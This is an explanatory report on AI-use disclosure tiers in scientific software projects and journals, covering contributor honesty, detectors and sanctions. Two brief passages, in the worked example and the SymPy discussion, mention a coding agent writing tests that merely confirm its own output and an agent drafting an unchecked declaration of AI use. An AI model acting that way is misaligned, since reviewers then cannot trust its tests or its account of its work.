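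Researchers give similar reasons for not declaring AI use, but the doctors' disclosure rate was far higher than the few per cent estimated for public statements about language models. The payment records may not explain the difference, because declaring consulting fees is also a much older custom and may be less embarrassing than declaring AI use. The records do make it possible to identify individual omissions and ask the people concerned about them. The United States now publishes company payments to doctors in a database called Open Payments. AI companies may hold logs of what an author asked a chatbot, but journals have no comparable database to check.

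## How scientific software projects sort AI use into tiers

Scientific software projects that accept code from outside contributors rely on them to report their AI use honestly, much as journals rely on authors, because reviewers usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote the code. Several projects therefore ask contributors how they used AI. Cantera, a library for simulating chemical reactions such as combustion, asks them to pick one of three tiers. Its developers debated the wording in public in December 2025 and had trouble separating limited use from extensive use.

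### Why reviewers want to know

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. According to Cantera's contributing guide, the contributor copies the code, edits the copy, adds tests for any new feature and runs the test suite. When the contributor submits the pull request, GitHub, which hosts the project, runs the tests again. Other developers then comment on the changes, and the contributor revises the code until a maintainer merges it into the main version or rejects it.

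Maintainers are often volunteers and may not have time to read everything. *Simplify Reactor evaluation/synchronization logic* (speth, 2025) rewrote part of the code Cantera uses to solve the equations for chemical reactors, and declared limited AI use. (Cantera's developers go by their GitHub usernames.) The reviewer apologised for not having time for a full review, supported the overall approach and trusted the tests to catch errors. But the tests ran only 78% of the changed lines, and the reviewer doubted that any test compared the heavily revised flow-reactor code with numerical results. The reviewer merged the change three days later. A reviewer in this position relies partly on the author's understanding of the code, so it matters whether the author designed it or accepted a model's design.

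Language models make this shortage of time worse, because they make code quicker to write but not to review. The *LLM tool policy* of GDAL, a library for geographic data, calls maintenance the constrained resource, meaning the time it takes to review a contribution, shorten it, fit it into a larger system and keep it from breaking other parts. Sometimes the text submitted with the code is what takes the time. A maintainer of Biopython, a library for computational biology, writes that many recent AI-generated pull requests contain fairly short code changes but wordy text that is exhausting to read.

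Errors in scientific code can also be hard to notice. A wrong sign in the formula for a force can make every result of a simulation wrong without crashing it. The *AI Usage Policy* of Avogadro, a molecule editor, singles out code for force fields, molecular dynamics and orbitals as needing substantial human review. The consortium behind MOM6, an ocean model, holds a human author accountable for the correctness and physical consistency of each contribution. It lets contributors use AI only if it helps them understand the code, not as a substitute for understanding it.

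Licensing is the third concern. Cantera's licence lets anyone reuse the code if they keep the copyright notices. A model may reproduce code from its training data that carries a stricter licence, such as the GPL, and Cantera could not simply include that code. GDAL's developers add that courts and lawmakers have not settled whether a model's output is a derived work of its training data, or whether a person can hold copyright in code that a model wrote.

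### Cantera's three statements

On 6 December 2025, in pull request 2066 to Cantera's repository, ischoegl (2025) proposed to permit AI use as long as contributors disclose it. As far as ischoegl knew, AI had produced only a negligible part of the existing code, so this was a good time to set a policy. The proposed text, Cantera's *[GH] Add AI statements to PR template and guide*, adds the same three statements to the contributing guide and to the template that contributors fill in for each pull request. Every contributor has to include one of the statements, even if they used no AI.

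| Tier | What AI contributed | Who designed the change | What the contributor says about review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The contributor | Nothing |
| Limited | Standard or boilerplate snippets, for example from code completion or brief questions to a model | The contributor, who made all decisions on design, logic and implementation | They manually reviewed the snippets |
| Extensive | Significant portions of the code or documentation, for example the output of a coding agent or substantial restructuring by a model | AI made some of the decisions on logic and implementation | They reviewed and understood everything AI generated |

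Boilerplate is routine code that looks much the same in every program. A coding agent is an AI tool that plans, writes and tests code over many steps with little human input.

Each statement covers both what AI did and what the contributor did. A contributor who submits an agent's code without reading it has no accurate option, because choosing "extensive" would correctly report the amount of AI use but falsely claim that they reviewed and understood the code. The guide rules out such contributions anyway, since it requires contributors to understand their changes and explain why they are correct.

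The guide also gives a short rule for choosing a tier. Use is limited if "AI helped with syntax, boilerplate, or standard patterns; you designed the solution". It is extensive if "AI suggested the approach, algorithm, or structure; you validated it works".

Cantera adopted the statements. The reactor change that speth proposed on 21 December 2025 already has a section headed "AI Statement (required)", with the draft's sentence for limited use. *Fix convergence failures in VCS constant TP solver* (speth, 2026), a pull request of 31 May 2026, has the same section with the sentence for extensive use. Both sentences match the draft word for word, except that they leave out the examples, so the developers' comments on the draft did not change the wording of these two tiers.

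In the May pull request, speth added that Claude Code, a coding agent, had implemented the fix, and named the model version. The template doesn't ask for these details, but they are easy to add because contributors copy a sentence from it into their description and can edit or extend it. The template's first draft had a check box for each tier, which wouldn't have allowed this. ischoegl replaced the boxes with sentences after speth pointed out in the discussion that GitHub would count empty boxes as unfinished tasks.

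### Where the boundaries fail

The template defines extensive use by how much of the code AI generated and what kind of decisions that code contains, whereas the guide's rule defines it by who had the idea. The two definitions agree for many pull requests, because an agent that writes the code often chooses the approach as well.

The guide and the template differ on how to classify a developer who takes an idea from a model but writes the code without it. One of the reviewers, bryanwweber, described asking a model for approaches and algorithms, discussing the trade-offs with it, and then generally doing the entire implementation alone. To bryanwweber, this felt closer to limited than to extensive use, though not strongly so. It counts as extensive under the guide's rule because AI suggested the algorithm, but it fits none of the template's tiers. The contributor had AI assistance, which rules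 out "none", AI influenced the design, which rules out "limited", and AI generated no code, which rules out "extensive".

The same contribution can fall into different tiers under the guide and the template. Suppose a contributor designs a new class of reactor and has an agent write 400 lines of routine code to connect it to Cantera's Python interface. Under the guide's rule, this is limited use, because the contributor designed the solution and AI supplied boilerplate. But the template lists the output of coding agents as an example of extensive use.

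A boundary based on the type of tool would not solve the problem either. In the discussion, speth wondered whether the tiers would be clearer to contributors if "limited" meant code completion tools and "extensive" meant agents, but noted that GitHub Copilot began as a completion tool and the name now also covers an agent. A contributor who used Copilot could therefore belong in either tier, and a reviewer who sees only the tool's name can't tell which.

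The proposal itself did not fit the tiers. Its AI statement reads, "Draft original, revised by AI for clarity, and final edits by human." "None" would be wrong because AI was involved. The statement for limited use mentions only code snippets, and this pull request consists of documentation. "Extensive" covers documentation, but it would imply that AI had made substantive decisions, when ischoegl reported only that AI had revised a draft. A reviewer learns more from the free-text sentence than from any of the three options.

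That sentence may also be incomplete. After the first comments, ischoegl added passages on licensing to the guide and told the other developers that AI had assisted with those passages too. Contributors can change a pull request many times before a maintainer merges it, and the draft has no instruction to update the AI statement when they do.

It is also unclear whether very small uses count as AI use at all. In a Lean community (2026) discussion, Alex Kontorovich described using Claude to search for theorem names and recall syntax, almost as often as using the documentation of Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. Kontorovich copies the relevant parts of the answers into the code, and asked whether the result counts as "AI-generated" or is still "mine". Cantera's statement for limited use covers this case well because it gives brief questions about common patterns as an example.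 A contributor who makes a hundred such queries is harder to place, because the draft does not specify how many snippets add up to a significant portion.

Licensing caused a separate disagreement. The first version asked contributors to ensure a model had not reproduced proprietary or incompatible code, and speth objected that nobody using a model can check this. The revised draft asks them not to submit such code "knowingly" and to take reasonable care to avoid copied snippets. It lets maintainers ask where AI-assisted code came from, have the contributor rewrite it by hand, or reject it. bryanwweber said that it was still unclear how a contributor could comply, and that most of these duties apply to any code, whoever wrote it. bryanwweber also wrote that "Low value is low value regardless of source" and proposed removing the mention of AI from a sentence about rejecting low-value contributions.

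If the same standards apply to all code, a statement about AI use is useful mainly for directing a reviewer's attention. A reviewer can use the tier to judge how closely to read a pull request, but not which lines to check.

### Limits, check boxes and descriptions

Other projects ask different questions, and no central body makes them agree. The Open Bioinformatics Foundation, to which Biopython belongs, discussed AI contributions and decided not to micromanage its member projects.

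Avogadro has more levels than Cantera, but it uses them to set a limit on AI use instead of asking contributors to report a level. In the forum thread Avogadro's *Policy on AI / LLM Contributions*, a maintainer first proposed only two categories: green for line-by-line suggestions under human oversight, and red for large changes or whole chunks of code. The maintainer also asked whether there should be a yellow one. The project later borrowed a scale from an article by Dan Shapiro, which runs from 0 to 5:

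- Level 0 is autocomplete and pasted snippets.
- Level 1 is a "coding intern" that writes unimportant snippets and boilerplate, which a person fully reviews.
- Level 2 is pair programming, in which the person still reviews every line.
- At level 3, AI writes most of the code and the person mainly reviews it.
- At level 4, the person manages agents that do the work.
- Level 5 is a software factory that runs without people.

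Avogadro's policy is that "levels 0 and 1 are probably fine" and that higher levels are not. The maintainer based this limit partly on trying Claude Opus 4.5, which was good at boilerplate but failed at more advanced mathematics and much of the chemistry. Newer models are far better at mathematics, so the limit may already be stricter than that reasoning supports. The requirement for human review is based on the need for correct results, which does not depend on one model's abilities.

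Shapiro's scale classifies who writes and reviews code but does not cover advice. Avogadro therefore lists separate examples. Contributors may discuss a high-level plan with a model or ask it for possible causes of a bug if a person implements the solution. This settles the case that troubled Cantera's reviewer. Small changes remain a problem. Another participant in the thread asked how the project would enforce its policy. The maintainer said it would rely on code review, but acknowledged that nobody can identify the source of a small change and wondered at what point many small changes add up.

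MDAnalysis, a library for analysing molecular simulations, has a single line in its template for a yes or no answer on AI use. Contributors don't have to decide whether their use was limited or extensive, but a "yes" is as vague as it is on a journal's form.

SPECTRE's *Policy about AI-assisted contributions* uses a checklist instead. Contributors to this scientific code tick a box if they used AI, then name the tools and say what they used them for. Two further boxes confirm that they have read and understood every line and that the contribution infringes no copyright or licence. A contributor who has not read all the code can leave the first of these boxes empty and still report AI use truthfully, whereas Cantera's statements combine AI use and human review. The copyright box, however, requires the kind of assurance that speth thought no user of a model could give.

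Contributors to SPECTRE who used no AI can delete the whole disclosure section, so a missing declaration is as ambiguous as it is at journals that require one only from authors who used a model. The project assures contributors that it never holds disclosure against them, and it explicitly encourages using AI for translation. But it refuses contributions written entirely by AI, so someone who truthfully declares that much AI use will have the work rejected.

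The *AI Policy* of SciPy, a widely used library for scientific computing, calls for the most detail. Contributors must disclose whether they used AI and, if so, name the tools, describe how they used them and specify which code or text is AI-generated. The project rejects any pull request without this disclosure, so contributors who didn't use AI must say so. Contributors also may not use AI to write the explanation of their changes, which should make a generic copied statement less likely. The *AI Policy* of FiPy, a program for solving partial differential equations, calls for nearly the same details, but only about "agentic assistance", so a contributor could apparently take an algorithm from a chatbot without declaring it.

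### One pull request under five rules

In this invented example, a contributor wants to add a faster solver for a set of equations. A chatbot suggests an algorithm, and the contributor discusses its weaknesses with the chatbot before choosing it. The contributor then writes all 200 lines of the solver by hand. A coding agent writes 300 lines of tests, which the contributor reads and understands. Everything the contributor declares is true.

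| Project | Result | What the reviewer doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cantera | "Extensive", because a chatbot suggested the algorithm and an agent wrote the tests | That the contributor wrote the solver by hand |
| Avogadro | No declaration. The discussion is allowed; the tests are level 1 if they count as boilerplate, and otherwise probably over the limit | Whether the contributor used AI at all |
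| MDAnalysis | "Yes" | Which tools the contributor used, for what, and how much |
| SPECTRE | AI box ticked, with the tools and two purposes: choosing an algorithm and writing tests | Exactly which lines AI wrote, unless the contributor adds this |
| SciPy | A description of both uses that identifies the tests as AI-generated | Whether the contributor read every test, unless they mention it |

Cantera's tier is defensible here but misleading. It puts this pull request in the same category as speth's solver fix, which Claude Code implemented. A reviewer with little time might carefully check the hand-written solver for a model's mistakes and pay less attention to the tests. The tests deserve at least as much attention, because reviewers rely on them when they can't check everything else. An agent can write a test that records the new solver's answer and then checks that the solver keeps giving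 it. Such a test would pass even if the answer were wrong. A useful test compares the answer with a known solution or with an independent program.

Shorter disclosure forms lose detail about which parts of a pull request a model supplied. Suppose it can supply any combination of the algorithm, the code and the tests. That gives 2³ = 8 combinations, including the one where it supplies nothing. A yes/no question only separates supplying nothing from the other seven. Cantera's three tiers distinguish no more of these combinations if everything an agent writes counts as extensive, as the template's example suggests. Use is extensive under the guide's rule if a model supplies the algorithm, and under the template if an agent writes the code or tests. The middle tier only separates out smaller uses, such as code completion.

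A label can also exaggerate AI use. CodeCarbon, a tool that estimates the carbon emissions of computing, has an *AI policy* that requires contributors to mark a pull request as "AI-vibecoded" if an agent generated the code, the description or the commit messages (the short notes accompanying each change). A contributor who wrote all the code by hand but let an agent write the description would have to use the same label as one who let the agent write everything.

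SPECTRE's checklist and SciPy's description can distinguish all eight combinations, but they take contributors more effort. For example, someone who rewrites half of an agent's tests has to decide which lines still count as AI-generated. Free text can also be vague, as it can at journals, and is harder to count than tiers.

A project could keep the convenience of tiers by asking contributors to choose one for each part of the pull request. In the invented example, the contributor would report that AI suggested the algorithm, wrote none of the solver and wrote all of the tests. The reviewer would then know to start with the tests. A separate question about review, like SPECTRE's, would let contributors admit that they had not read some of the code, and they would not have to misstate how they used AI to do so.

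## How truthfully contributors report their tier

Scientific software projects began asking for AI declarations so recently that the most direct evidence on whether the declarations are accurate is a forum post about SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A SymPy developer wrote it in j-bowhay's thread *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy*, about a week after SymPy approved its policy and linked to it from the pull request template. Most pull requests since then had included some kind of AI statement, such as that the contributor had used AI to review the code. The developer had not seen anyone deny using AI when all the code was clearly AI-generated, but thought contributors commonly understated their use.

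In the post's one example, a contributor declared that they had used AI only for high-level discussion and guidance on review, and had written all the code and tests by hand. The developer thought AI had clearly written the tests, and suspected it had written the declaration too. The pull request would have been fine with better tests, but the contributor deleted their GitHub account when the developer said the tests were obviously AI-generated. Under Cantera's tiers, the declared use would probably count as "limited", whereas tests written by a coding agent would count as "extensive".

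This is weak evidence. The developer gave no counts, judged authorship by the look of the code and had seen only about a week of pull requests. The contributor never confirmed the suspicion, and people may delete an account after being wrongly accused as well as after being caught in a lie. The developer could also notice only obvious AI use. A contributor who tidied up a model's code and then denied using one would not have stood out, so flat denial may be more common than it seemed.

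Even if an AI did write the tests, the contributor may not have lied. A coding agent can write both the code and the description of a pull request. If an agent wrote this declaration, the contributor may have submitted it without checking that it was true.

### Why reports should bunch at "limited"

An author chooses between declaring model use and staying silent, but a contributor who has to pick a tier has three options. The expected loss from reporting tier t is

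L(t) = c_t + p_t × F + h_t,

where c_t is the cost of the extra review that the tier brings, p_t the chance that a reviewer shows the report to be too low, F the penalty in that case, and h_t the contributor's discomfort at understating. For an accurate report, p_t and h_t are zero. The contributor picks the tier with the smallest loss.

The table gives invented figures, in days of delay, for a contributor whose agent wrote most of the code. The penalty F is 20 days.

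| Tier reported | Extra review, c_t | Chance of exposure, p_t | Expected penalty, p_t × F | Discomfort, h_t | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Limited | 1 | 2% | 0.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Extensive (accurate) | 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

"Limited" is the most convenient answer for a contributor because it avoids most of the extra review and is hard to disprove. A reviewer can refute "none" by recognising that an agent wrote the tests. To refute "limited", the reviewer must also show that the tests are a significant portion of the change, which the contributor can dispute in good faith.

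Contributors whose use was limited have less to gain from understating it. If reporting "none" carried the same 2% risk and one day of discomfort for them, the expected burden would be 1.4 days, compared with one day for reporting truthfully. Reports should therefore cluster at "limited", where some would be accurate and many would belong one tier higher.

The prediction depends on the figures. If nobody could detect a flat denial and contributors felt little discomfort about making one, reports would cluster at "none" instead. If extensive use added only two days of review, the contributor in the table would report it accurately.

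Projects' rules change the consequences of reporting truthfully. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, Jake suggested requiring first-time contributors to write their code themselves and enforcing this through the declaration, which Jake called imperfect. A newcomer who truthfully reported extensive use would then lose the whole contribution. NumPy and SciPy both reject any pull request without a disclosure, but that rule adds no penalty for a vague or understated one.

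*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes other approaches. Kornia, a computer vision library, has tiers for human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated code. Its maintainers acknowledge that the boundary between the last two is fuzzy and do not penalize contributors over it. This protects people who misjudge their tier, but it also removes the penalty for deliberately picking the lower one. The developers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript, promise no penalty for using AI and threaten to reject pull requests that they suspect of undisclosed use. Contributors therefore risk less by reporting truthfully and more by staying silent, although a contributor who understates their use has still disclosed something.

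Some inaccurate reports overstate AI use. The moderators of the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, required authors to disclose AI-written text until July. They found that some people who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary disclosures, while many low-effort AI-generated posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited the text. The moderators had the detector Pangram to help them judge, so their account is somewhat better evidence than one developer's impression, but they published no counts. On a form with three tiers, both errors would move reports towards the middle tier.

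### What the counts can test

No project seems to have published a count of its tier statements. At Cantera, speth declared limited use in one pull request and extensive use in another, so at least one developer there reports the top tier. An established developer probably has less to lose from reporting extensive use than a newcomer unknown to the reviewers.

Counting the reports in each tier would not show how many are truthful. A project might receive 100 pull requests, of which 30 involved no AI, 30 limited use and 40 extensive use. If contributors reported "limited" for half of the last group, the project would record 30, 50 and 20, and 40% of the "limited" reports would be too low. A project with entirely honest contributors and a true split of 30, 50 and 20 would record the same numbers.

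Researchers therefore need a second record of AI use to compare with the tier. They could use the labels that some coding agents add to commits (saved sets of changes to the code), since the contributor doesn't have to write them. Finding many pull requests with both an agent's label and a "limited" statement would support the prediction. Researchers would still need to check each one, because Cantera's guide arguably allows "limited" when an agent only wrote boilerplate. They could also test whether "limited" reports become more common after a project tightens its review of extensive use.

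Commit labels miss a lot of AI use. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that the most widely adopted tool, GitHub Copilot, is nearly invisible in commit history. Some projects also tell contributors to leave the labels out, so a missing label there may mean that the contributor followed the rules. Hora and colleagues cite Requests, a popular Python library, which accepts AI-assisted code but requires contributors to remove any tag that names a language model as co-author.

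Classifying pull requests by who submitted them can also miss agent use. *AgenTag* (2026) reports that contributors disclosed agent assistance in the text of at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human in the research dataset AIDev.

Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring compliance in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*. They searched pull requests from January to September 2026 for declared AI use, after removing the template wording so that a request for a declaration would not count as one. In eight scientific Python projects outside quantum computing, all of which ask for disclosure in their templates, the median project had a declaration on 4.56% of its pull requests. The median for eleven quantum projects, only three of which ask, was 0.43%.

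The tenfold gap does not show that asking for disclosure increases it, because the rates varied more within each group than between the two, and the groups differ in many ways besides their templates. A few people can also dominate a project's numbers. In one project, half of the commits made in 2026 included a disclosure, but one maintainer had written 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

The 4.56% does not necessarily contradict the SymPy developer, who saw a statement on most pull requests, because Li and colleagues looked for declared use and should not have counted statements that the contributor used no AI. Their period may also include months before some of the templates asked about AI use. Nobody can convert the 4.56% into a declaration probability without knowing how many of these pull requests involved AI. In Li and colleagues' survey, 715 of 917 respondents had used AI for quantum computing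 tasks, but those tasks include reading papers and learning concepts, and most of these tasks never lead to a pull request.

The survey is more useful for checking the claim of human review in Cantera's statement for extensive use. Of the 621 people who told Li and colleagues how they verify AI-generated code, 79% said they review it manually and 5% said they don't verify it at all. If some of the 21% who did not mention manual review skip it when they contribute to a project, they could report the right tier and still falsely claim human review.

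Declarations do not seem to spare maintainers the work of finding out how contributors used AI. After a 2026 quantum software hackathon, maintainers described spending time on this even when the contribution was otherwise acceptable. Yet when nine maintainers and 16 contributors answered open questions, only one person in each group mentioned disclosure, while review burden came up far more often.

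### The dispute over GHC's policy

The bunching prediction assumes that a truthful report brings stricter review. In July 2026, the developers of GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, argued about whether it does and whether that is fair. Simon Peyton Jones (2026) had circulated a draft policy that asked contributors to disclose language-model use and described disclosure as an acknowledgement, not a weakness.

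Moritz Angermann (2026) objected that the draft policy would reward concealment. Someone who disclosed AI-generated code would get a stricter review, while someone who hid it would get an ordinary one unless a reviewer found out. A contributor who used no model would also get an ordinary review, but may still face accusations. Contributors who disclose honestly would automatically end up in the less trusted group. Angermann also argued that the draft's defenders could not easily claim both that disclosure justifies stricter review and that it does not make anyone a second-class contributor.

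Julian Ospald, who defended the draft although his own views against AI were stronger than those in it, replied that reviewers need the context because they already adjust their reviews to what they know about the author. If a developer who knows part of the compiler well lets a model rewrite it, reviewers can no longer tell how much effort went into each part. Ospald compared disclosure to the old courtesy of saying where copied code came from. The policy would also protect those who disclose, because a reviewer could not reject a change merely for being AI-generated.

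Angermann answered that the policy only tolerates and classifies people who use language models and does not protect them. Ospald then confirmed personally distrusting changes made with heavy AI assistance, and said that disclosure would let a reviewer with that view leave the change to someone else. In the tier model, the policy would rule out the worst consequence of a truthful report, outright rejection, but the contributor might still have to wait for a willing reviewer.

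Ospald's best example also supports using a description rather than a tier. In it, a trusted developer says Claude helped with a huge task and asks reviewers to look more carefully at one part. That request gives reviewers the context they need and is more about the code than the developer, whereas a tier covers the whole contribution.

Peyton Jones then revised the draft to be neutral about whether language models are good or bad. One developer withdrew their support because the new text no longer stated a preference for human-written code. Another, who writes scientific software, argued that the declaration adds little to the rule that contributors must understand and take responsibility for their changes. They said that declaring tools doesn't improve the code of conscientious contributors, and that anyone willing to evade the responsibility rule can leave out the declaration too. This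 is a good objection to using declarations as a quality check, but it doesn't address Ospald's point that an honest declaration can help a reviewer decide where to look.

By 26 July, Angermann had concluded that the two sides had been talking past each other. If some developers do not fully accept AI-assisted work even when the contributor meets every other requirement, a declaration not only records where code came from but also marks the contributor as someone who works in a way the project disapproves of. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) describes how developers are likely to respond. They may emphasise AI involvement, hide it or describe it ambiguously, depending on the norms they perceive. A loosely defined middle tier makes ambiguous descriptions easier to give.

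Nobody in the GHC debate had data on how contributors respond to such a policy. Both sides agreed that the project could not force anyone to disclose, and Ospald's answer was to assume that contributors are truthful.

A developer on the team that maintains Python makes the opposite assumption, writing in the discussion *I am concerned about LLM code in Python* that reviewers can't trust contributors to disclose AI use and should assume that every pull request involved it. The developer considers disclosure a courtesy to the reviewer and thinks it would be naive to read anything into its absence. The developer speaks only for themselves, and treats any pull request as possibly hostile for reasons not specific to language models.

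Li and colleagues' figures support the point about silence. Suppose a project had the median declaration rate they found, 4.56%, and AI helped with 40% of its pull requests. Contributors would have declared about one in nine of the assisted pull requests, and a pull request without a declaration would still have a 37% chance of being AI-assisted. An explicit "none" could be better evidence than silence, but no one has measured how much better.

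### What studies of project policies have measured

Researchers have studied disclosure rules far more than contributors' answers. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found 118 AI policies among 1,000 popular GitHub repositories, and 51% of them required disclosure. Their larger study with Zacchiroli covers 281 policies from the 2,000 most popular repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of these policies, 48.8% require disclosure, 4.6% state that it is unnecessary, and the rest contain no guidance on it.

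Few of these policies require contributors to state how much AI they used. Hora and colleagues counted 122 requirements about what a disclosure must contain, and only 16 (13%) concerned the extent of use. A description of the use was most common (46%), followed by the name of the tool (33%). Tiers like Cantera's are still unusual, though Hora and colleagues expect three-level schemes to spread and to make AI use harder to omit. That may be true of complete omission, but the SymPy example suggests that a contributor who feels obliged to declare something can still declare too little.

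In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined the rules of 67 prominent projects and the discussions around them. They divide the projects into 14 that mainly exclude AI contributions, 40 that allow them under AI-specific conditions, and 13 that apply their ordinary quality standards whether or not a contributor used AI. They found the same tension as in the GHC debate. Maintainers want disclosure so they can decide how closely to review a change, but contributors may worry that it will lead to different treatment. Many projects respond by saying they do not intend to police tools.

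*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, classifies the policies of 86 organisations by their stance, their main concerns and whether they require disclosure. RedMonk compiled the list from policies it could find and from readers' suggestions.

None of these studies measured compliance. Hora and Robbes say it is unclear whether the required disclosures appear in issues, pull requests and commits. Written rules are weak evidence that they do. Hora and colleagues cite earlier research on contribution guidelines in general, which found that most projects depart from the process their guidelines prescribe.

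### Reviewers who had agreed not to use a model

The best evidence on whether people keep to the level of AI use they chose comes from peer review. ICML, a machine learning conference, tested a ban on reviewers' use of language models in a randomised trial, and the organisers also checked compliance with the ban outside the trial. Everyone under the ban had either asked for it or said they would accept either policy.

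*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 of these reviewers used a language model in at least one review. They wrote 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. A person examined every flagged review, and the organisers estimated the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001. They removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews broke the rule. Some reviewers wrote in to admit the violation and accept responsibility.

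The organisers say the check could catch only some of the most careless cases, so the true number of violations is higher. The 1% also understates the rate among reviewers under the ban, since it includes reviews by people who were allowed to use a model. In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey, more than a fifth of responding reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, which also suggests a higher figure.

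These reviewers risked having their own papers rejected. A contributor who reports too low a tier usually risks only a rejected pull request and some embarrassment, so a project has little reason to expect contributors to be more careful. However, the ICML reviewers had made a promise about future work, and some may have meant it until a deadline approached. A contributor picks a tier after finishing the work and should know whether the report is true, which may make a false one more uncomfortable. The ICML figures therefore don't give a rate of false "none" statements in software. They also don't show how often people report extensive use as limited, because the rule banned all use.

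ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* required authors who wanted nobody to use a model on their paper to be willing to follow the same rule when they reviewed. Some reviewers may therefore also have accepted the ban for the sake of their own submission, regardless of how they worked, much as a contributor might pick "limited" to get an easier review.

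## Checks and rules that rely less on self-report

Journals and software projects can check for undeclared model use themselves, or judge submissions in ways that make a false declaration matter less. Most of these measures still depend partly on the submitter's honesty.

### Detectors

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text that people wrote, but they miss much of what language models write. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested the detector Pangram on 5,000 abstracts that PNAS published before ChatGPT. It flagged one, a false-positive rate of 0.02%. They also had 23 language models rewrite 400 of the journal's abstracts by condensing each one to its key points and expanding these into a new abstract. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human-written, but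 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model tested.

In two smaller tests, Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, raised no false alarms. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested them on 200 human-written texts. A sample of 200 is too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts would still have a 13% chance of flagging none of the 200.

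The false-positive rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. Both detectors can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT "AI", but GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results.

Combining detectors catches more AI text but flags more innocent authors. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a separate detector for each of the 23 models and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Together the detectors caught nearly every rewrite, but they flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts because each made mistakes on different ones. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human-written abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. New models and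 detector updates can suddenly change these rates. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested.

A false-positive rate doesn't by itself show how many flags are wrong. Suppose that the authors of 10,000 submissions all declare no AI use, and that a journal's detector flags 1% of human-written papers and 65% of papers written with a model. (Pangram caught between 55% and 74% of the rewrites, depending on the field.) Let u be the share of authors who used a model anyway, f the false-positive rate and s the share of their papers that the detector catches. The share of flags that are wrong is then

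(1 − u)f / [(1 − u)f + us].

| Authors who used a model, u | Honest authors flagged | Users flagged | Users missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 65 | 35 | 60% |
| 10% | 90 | 650 | 350 | 12% |
| 50% | 50 | 3,250 | 1,750 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 5,850 | 3,150 | 0.2% |

If undeclared use is as common as the marker words suggest, most flags correctly identify papers that a model helped to write, but 50 honest authors in the third row would still be flagged. At Pangram's false-positive rate of 0.02%, only one would be. With the 23 combined detectors and 10% undeclared use, more than 1,000 honest authors would be flagged, and more than half of all flags would be wrong.

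A detector can also correctly flag AI use that isn't misconduct. Karr and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of abstracts without seeing the rest of the paper. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. But when the organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track had GPT-5.5 proofread or lightly copy-edit ten passages, Pangram flagged none of them. Gemini may have rewritten more, because Karr and colleagues' prompt required at least some changes and did not limit them to grammar.

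Exempt editing can therefore produce far more unfair flags than one would expect from the false-positive rate. Suppose that 5,000 of the 10,000 authors used no model, 4,000 used one only for exempt editing, and 1,000 used one in ways they should have declared. If the detector flags 1%, 50% and 65% of these groups, respectively, it flags 2,700 authors, of whom 2,050 (76%) broke no rule. The title of *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) indicates that peer review has the same problem.

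Detectors also can't measure a model's contribution to the research. Karr and colleagues point out that the scores reflect traces of a model in the wording, not who had the ideas. If a model proposed the hypothesis and carried out the analysis, but the author wrote every sentence unaided, a detector would miss the model's role, even though researchers care more about declaring a model's hypotheses than its language editing.

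### Sanctions

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, revised its retraction guidance in September 2025. In the passage quoted in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE recommends retracting papers with "any form of misrepresentation", such as fraud, identity theft and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)". Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* also lists undisclosed AI use among the criteria for retraction.

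Not every undeclared use should lead to retraction. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) describe retraction as a way to alert readers to findings they can't rely on, "not to punish the authors". An editor who finds that a model invented the data has a clear case for retraction. If a model only polished the English of a sound paper, the list of examples supports retraction, but the stated purpose of retraction does not. COPE leaves the decision to the editor and suggests considering an expression of concern (a published warning to readers) when there is too little information to judge a paper's reliability.

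It is unclear how often journals retract papers for undeclared use of language models. Sokolov's *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026* reports that 23.6% of retractions in 2025 had a tag for computer-aided or computer-generated content. The tag doesn't distinguish papers with undeclared model use from papers that a model had filled with nonsense.

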